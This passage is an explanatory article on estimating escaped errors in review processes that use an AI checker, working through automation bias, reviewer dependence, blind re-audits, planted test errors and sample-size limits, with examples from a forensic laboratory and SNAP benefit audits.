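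Undetected errors distort a comparison between two groups less than they distort the error rates themselves, provided that errors are equally likely to be found in both groups. If the geriatric unit recorded only one error in a hundred under either system, the double check still reduced errors by 29%, although both recorded rates were far too low. Another trial in the systematic review did not meet this condition. Its researchers examined charts to find errors in single-checked insulin doses, but relied on nurses to report their own errors anonymously when doses were double-checked. Double checks would have looked better in that trial even if they had prevented no errors. A company that compares revert rates before and after adopting AI has a similar problem if its developers now fix defects in changes they would once have reverted.

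## Building an estimate for a real review process

Most escaped errors are never discovered, so an organisation has to estimate its escape rate from separate measurements and then check the estimate with a thorough audit. The calculation starts with the batch of 10,000 items from the first worked example. All of its inputs are illustrative, and an organisation would have to replace them with its own figures.

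### From 100 escaped errors to 381

For 10,000 items with an error rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%, the simple product gives 100 escaped errors. Now suppose that 80% of the items are easy, with an error rate of 2% and a miss rate of 10%, and the other 20% are hard, with rates of 17% and 60%. The averages across all items are still 5% and 20%, but the reviewer now misses 16 of the 160 errors in easy items and 204 of the 340 in hard items, for a total of 220. The covariance between error rate and miss rate accounts for the extra 120.

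Next, suppose an AI checker has already passed all 10,000 items and the reviewer knows this. If automation bias raises both of her miss rates by half, to 15% and 90%, 330 errors go undetected.

Raising the rates by half is a crude rule, since it would turn any miss rate above 67% into one above 100%. The weights from the dependence formula avoid this problem. A weight of 39%, as in Skitka's experiment with students, gives miss rates of 45% and 76% and a total of 329 escaped errors. This total is nearly identical to the first method's by coincidence, but it includes 72 errors in easy items, compared with 24 under the first method. Knowing which method is more accurate would therefore help in deciding which items to review again.

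A quota then leads the reviewer to approve 30% of the items unread, whether or not they contain an error. All 150 errors in those items escape, along with 70% of the 330, or 231, for a total of 381.

Finally, the organisation adds a second reviewer with a nominal miss rate of 20%. How much she helps depends on how closely her misses follow the first reviewer's, and the table uses the nuclear engineers' formulas for moderate and high dependence:

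| Step | Share of errors missed | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simple product | 20% | 100 |
| Easy and hard items | 44% | 220 |
| Automation bias | 66% | 330 |
| 30% of items approved unread | 76% | 381 |
| Second reviewer, independent | 15% | 76 |
| Second reviewer, moderate dependence | 24% | 120 |
| Second reviewer, high dependence | 46% | 229 |

The fuller estimate is between 4 and 11 times the 20 escaped errors we would expect from multiplying the two reviewers' 20% miss rates alone.

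### Which inputs matter most

The steps in the table are a poor guide to the importance of each input, because their size depends on their order. Unread approvals add only 51 errors in the table, since by that point the reviewer already misses two-thirds of the errors in what she reads. Applied directly to the simple product, they would add 120. A fairer test is to start from the full estimate with moderate dependence and change one assumption at a time:

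| Change to the full estimate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| All items equally difficult | 80 |
| No automation bias | 96 |
| Reviewer reads every item | 104 |
| Second reviewer independent | 76 |
| Second reviewer highly dependent | 229 |
| No second reviewer | 381 |

Dependence between the reviewers matters most here, and few organisations have any data on it. A manager who can make only one extra measurement should probably find out how often the second reviewer catches what the first missed.

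The error rate matters too, although halving it would halve the result only if the miss rates stayed the same.

### Counting one effect twice

Each adjustment is valid only if the figure it modifies doesn't already include the effect being adjusted for. Suppose a manager secretly plants errors in ordinary work and finds that the first reviewer misses 76% of them. That figure includes errors in items she never read and errors she missed because she trusted the AI checker. If the planted errors resemble the natural ones, the manager can multiply 5% by 76% and stop. Adding 30% for unread items would count them again.

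Double counting is harder to notice with a second reviewer. Suppose she also misses 10% of errors in easy items and 60% in hard ones, and nothing else links her misses to the first reviewer's. Most of the 381 errors that reach her are in hard items, so she misses 196 of them, or 51%. Shared difficulty alone therefore gives a dependence weight of about 39%, closer to the high level than to the moderate one. If an analyst models difficulty this way and also applies the formula for high dependence within each group, the estimate rises from 196 to 289. The higher estimate is justified only if something else links the reviewers, such as a shared checklist.

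Analysts can avoid most of these mistakes by recording with each miss rate which errors it covers, whether the reviewer could see the machine's result, and whether it includes items the reviewer didn't read.

### Re-auditing approved items

Re-auditing randomly chosen approved items directly measures the share that contain an error. If the first reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the correct items she reads, she approves 8,835 correct items along with the 381 faulty ones, so 4.1% of approved items contain an error. If an organisation re-audited 400 approved items and found errors in 16, the 95% confidence interval for this share would run from about 2.5% to 6.4%. The simple product implies 1.16%, which is below that interval, so even a sample of 400 would be enough to reject it.

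The re-auditor should not know what the first reviewer concluded. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center does this for firearms evidence. Normally the second examiner can see the first one's notes and conclusions. In a blind verification the laboratory hides them, and a manager compares the two results afterwards. In other kinds of review, an organisation could also mix in some rejected items, so the re-auditor can't assume everything in the pile has passed. It could then also measure the false-alarm rate.

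Re-auditors miss errors too. If they find only 80% of the errors in the sample, an observed rate of 4% means a true rate of 5%. Planting some errors in the re-audit sample would show how large this correction should be.

A re-audit also needs to be independent of anyone who gains from a low figure. In SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, states re-check a sample of their own benefit decisions. They review about 50,000 cases a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) re-reviews about half of those, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. The results determine each state's official error rate, which at one time could earn the state a bonus or a penalty. In a 2015 audit, *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate*, the USDA Office of Inspector General found that private consultants or state committees in all eight states visited had worked to explain errors away instead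 of reporting them. It concluded that the process understated the error rate, and that federal re-reviews had been too weak to prevent this.

The agency that runs SNAP objected that the inspectors had examined less than 2% of the relevant cases. The inspectors replied that they had chosen the cases at random. This is a good answer because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on the share of cases it covers. But the sample contained only 140 cases, so it is better for showing that a problem exists than for measuring how far the official rate was off. The inspectors recommended that the agency consider reviewing the cases itself or giving the job to a third party.

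### Planting errors that reviewers don't recognise

A re-audit measures how many errors escape review, but not what share of errors the reviewers catch. Planted errors measure that share if they resemble natural ones. The best models for them are real errors from the organisation's own work, including ones that the re-audit found, because errors modelled only on those that reviewers caught would be too easy to detect.

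Planted errors should also be rare enough to leave the overall error rate almost unchanged. Planting one in every 100 items would raise the rate from 5% to about 6%, but the organisation would need 10,000 items to test reviewers on 100 planted errors. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers miss before the work reaches a customer.

The Houston laboratory has shown that secret testing is practical on a large scale. Its quality division, which is separate from the analysts, imitated the packaging, offence types and wording of ordinary cases. Staff invented suspects using an online name generator, diluted pure drugs to resemble street drugs, and registered volunteers' fingerprints in a local database under aliases. Between 2015 and 2018 the division submitted 973 such cases. The laboratory completed 901, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

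Hundl and colleagues also note that the correct answer isn't always certain, a difficulty that other organisations would share. A volunteer may handle a can without leaving a usable print, so the laboratory accepts a result of "no prints" if the analyst followed the right procedure. Counting every such case as a miss would make the analysts look worse than they are.

The secrecy is worth the trouble because people may perform differently when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms*, which reports preliminary results from such a programme, notes that open tests may overstate accuracy because they don't resemble casework and are often too easy. In a 1977 national study cited by Hundl and colleagues, laboratories had more misses and more false alarms on secret samples than on samples they knew were tests.

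### Measuring the effect of the machine

To measure automation bias, an organisation can give the same reviewers two comparable sets of items, showing the AI checker's verdicts for one set and hiding them for the other. It should decide at random which set comes first and which one shows the verdicts. Both sets should include errors that the checker misses, because the adjustment concerns those errors. They should also include errors that the checker catches, or reviewers may soon learn to ignore its verdicts.

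Estimating precisely how the checker's verdict affects the miss rate takes more cases than one might expect. Suppose reviewers miss 44 of 100 errors without the verdict and 66 of 100 with it, as in the worked estimate. The difference is 22 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 35 points.

Gan and Gan also recommend testing the checker alone on the same items. In the middle case of their model, people alone catch 50% of errors, the checker alone would catch about 80%, and people using the checker should catch 91%. If a test found that reviewers with the checker caught only 80%, the reviewers would be adding nothing, perhaps because they accepted the checker's verdicts.

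A shortfall can have other causes, such as overlapping evidence or a checker that reports only "pass" or "fail", which gives people less information than the model assumes. The test also has to include correct items. In this example, the standard error of the sensitivity is about 0.25 with 100 errors and 100 correct items, and 0.16 with 400 correct items.

### Finding unread approvals

Review times can reveal items that a reviewer approved too quickly to have read. An organisation can time people who read similar items carefully, find the shortest plausible time, and count the approvals that took less. Ghanem suggests comparing the median review time with the time available, but a median can hide these fast approvals, so the manager has to look at how the times are spread. For example, if a reviewer approves 30% of items within five seconds and spends three to six minutes on each of the others,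 her median time is still more than three minutes.

The count of very fast approvals gives only a minimum for the number of approvals made without careful reading, because a reviewer can leave a document open while she does something else. The obvious planted errors described earlier provide a second test of whether reviewers are reading carefully.

Ghanem also recommends comparing how often people overrule a machine with how often the machine is wrong. If 5% of the items that the AI checker passed contain an error and the reviewer rejects only 1% of those items, she can catch at most a fifth of the errors. But a high rejection rate doesn't show that a reviewer catches most errors. The first reviewer in the worked estimate rejects almost 8% of the items, which is more than the error rate, but 665 of her 784 rejections are false alarms.

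### How many cases are enough

If a reviewer misses 20 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for her miss rate runs from about 13% to 29%. In the simple product, this uncertainty alone turns an estimate of 100 escaped errors into a range of 67 to 144. If she misses 80 of 400, the interval narrows to 16% to 24%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many planted errors.

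Estimating the error rate requires a large sample for the same reason. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting guide, cites a Swedish study whose researchers expected preventable harm in about 5% of hospital admissions and calculated that they needed 2,000 records to estimate that rate to within one percentage point.

A re-audit that finds no errors only sets an upper limit on the error rate. If a share p of approved items contains an error, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n clean items support a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. The limit is about 7% for 40 clean items, and a limit of 1% requires about 300. In the worked estimate, 4.1% of the items approved by the first reviewer contain an error, so a manager who re-audited 40 of them would have about an 18% chance of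 finding no errors.

The number 3 applies at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels, which matters if the consequences of being wrong are serious. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n, or 11% for 40 clean items. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that anyone who reports zero events should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the re-auditor misses 20% of errors, the 95% limit for 40 apparently clean items rises to about 9%.

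All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tested several AI code-review methods on eight cases, running each method three times per case. One method found the planted defect in 22 of its 24 runs and another in 14. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only 1.7% of the time. But repeated runs on the same case usually gave the same result, and when Kwon analyzed the results by case, the figure rose to 6.25%, above the usual 5% threshold. He also found no false claims among 178, but declined to use the corresponding upper limit of about 2% on the rate of false claims, partly because the claims were not independent.

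The same problem arises when several reviewers see the same planted errors. Suppose five reviewers each check the same 20 errors and miss 20% overall. If their results on the same error have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 results contain about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval for the miss rate widens to about 10% to 36%. It is therefore usually better to plant more distinct errors than to show the same ones to more people.

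### A published example with benefit payments

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* varies its assumptions one at a time, as in the second table above. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. The simulation uses errors that auditors recorded in 2024 to estimate how many of the 27 jurisdictions at or above 6% could get below it by reviewing cases before payment. The simulation assumes that in an ordinary check, a reviewer spends 10 minutes on one part of a case and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there. It assumes that checking an AI flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time.

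Under the main assumptions, 19 jurisdictions reach the target by checking AI flags alone, and 26 do so when reviewers also make ordinary checks of unflagged cases. The table shows how these numbers change:

| Assumption varied | AI flags alone | Flags and ordinary checks |
|---|---|---|
| Types of error the AI can detect: narrow to broad | 14 to 27 | 25 to 27 |
| Detectable errors that it flags: 60% to 100% | 17 to 21 | 25 to 27 |
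| Flagged errors that reviewers correct: 60% to 100% | 17 to 21 | 24 to 27 |
| Success of ordinary checks: 50% to 90% | 19 | 26 to 27 |

The types of error the AI can detect matter more than how reliably it detects them. An applicant's undisclosed job may leave no trace in the documents, so a better detection rate for typing mistakes won't help find it.

In the simulation, using risk scores to choose cases for ordinary review costs a median of about seven times as much as combining those scores with AI flags, across jurisdictions where both methods reach the target. If ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the ratio falls to 2.8. The combined approach is cheaper in most jurisdictions in every scenario, so this ranking is more reliable than any particular ratio.

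Varying one rate at a time doesn't cover cases where several rates are wrong together. If the flagging rate and the correction rate were both 60%, 36% of detectable errors would be corrected, compared with 64% in the main setting.

The fixed rates also leave out differences in difficulty, although these would not necessarily make the result worse. Suppose that three-quarters of detectable errors are easy, with a 95% chance at each stage, and the rest are hard, with a 35% chance. Both averages are still 80%, but the corrected share rises from 64% to about 71%. Here the AI and the reviewer both have to succeed, so it helps if they succeed on the same errors. (If the 80% correction rate comes from flagged errors, the original 64% is already correct.)

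A more serious omission is the AI's effect on the reviewers. In the simulation, ordinary checks still succeed half the time on cases the AI has not flagged, as though reviewers didn't know that it had found nothing. Automation bias could lower that rate, but the simulation tests only higher ones. Simulated false flags take up reviewers' time but never lead them to change a correct payment. The data also omit any errors that the auditors missed or explained away. The paper acknowledges that real performance may differ and proposes pilots to measure how accurately reviewers resolve flags in their normal work.

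### Reporting the result

A single figure of 120 escaped errors would conceal how much of the worked estimate is judgment. If automation bias and unread approvals turned out not to exist and the second reviewer were independent, the estimate would be 44. With both problems and high dependence, it would be 229. This range is not a confidence interval, because nobody has measured how likely each combination is. A manager could report it like this:

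About 120 of every 10,000 items leave review with an undetected error, though the number could plausibly be from 40 to 230. We assume that 5% of items contain an error, that two-thirds of the errors are in the hardest fifth of the items, and that the first reviewer approves up to 30% of items without reading them. The largest uncertainty is how often the second reviewer catches errors the first missed. The estimate expires after six months, or sooner if the AI checker, the reviewers' workload or pay, or the mix of items changes.

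The conditions in the last sentence matter because the inputs change with the process. Ghanem recommends measuring the coincident-failure ratio again after every change of model, vendor or fine-tuning. The same reasoning applies to a new quota or a large fall in the error rate, since either can change how carefully people check. A fixed expiry date is still useful because reviewers can gradually lose skill or come to trust a machine more without any event that prompts a new test.

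Regular re-audits can show that an estimate is wrong before it expires. If the second reviewer also wrongly rejects 10% of correct items, an estimate of 120 escaped errors means about 1.5% of the items both reviewers approved contain an error. If that estimate is right, five or more errors would turn up in a re-audit of 100 such items only about 2% of the time. A manager who finds that many should stop using the estimate and measure the inputs again.
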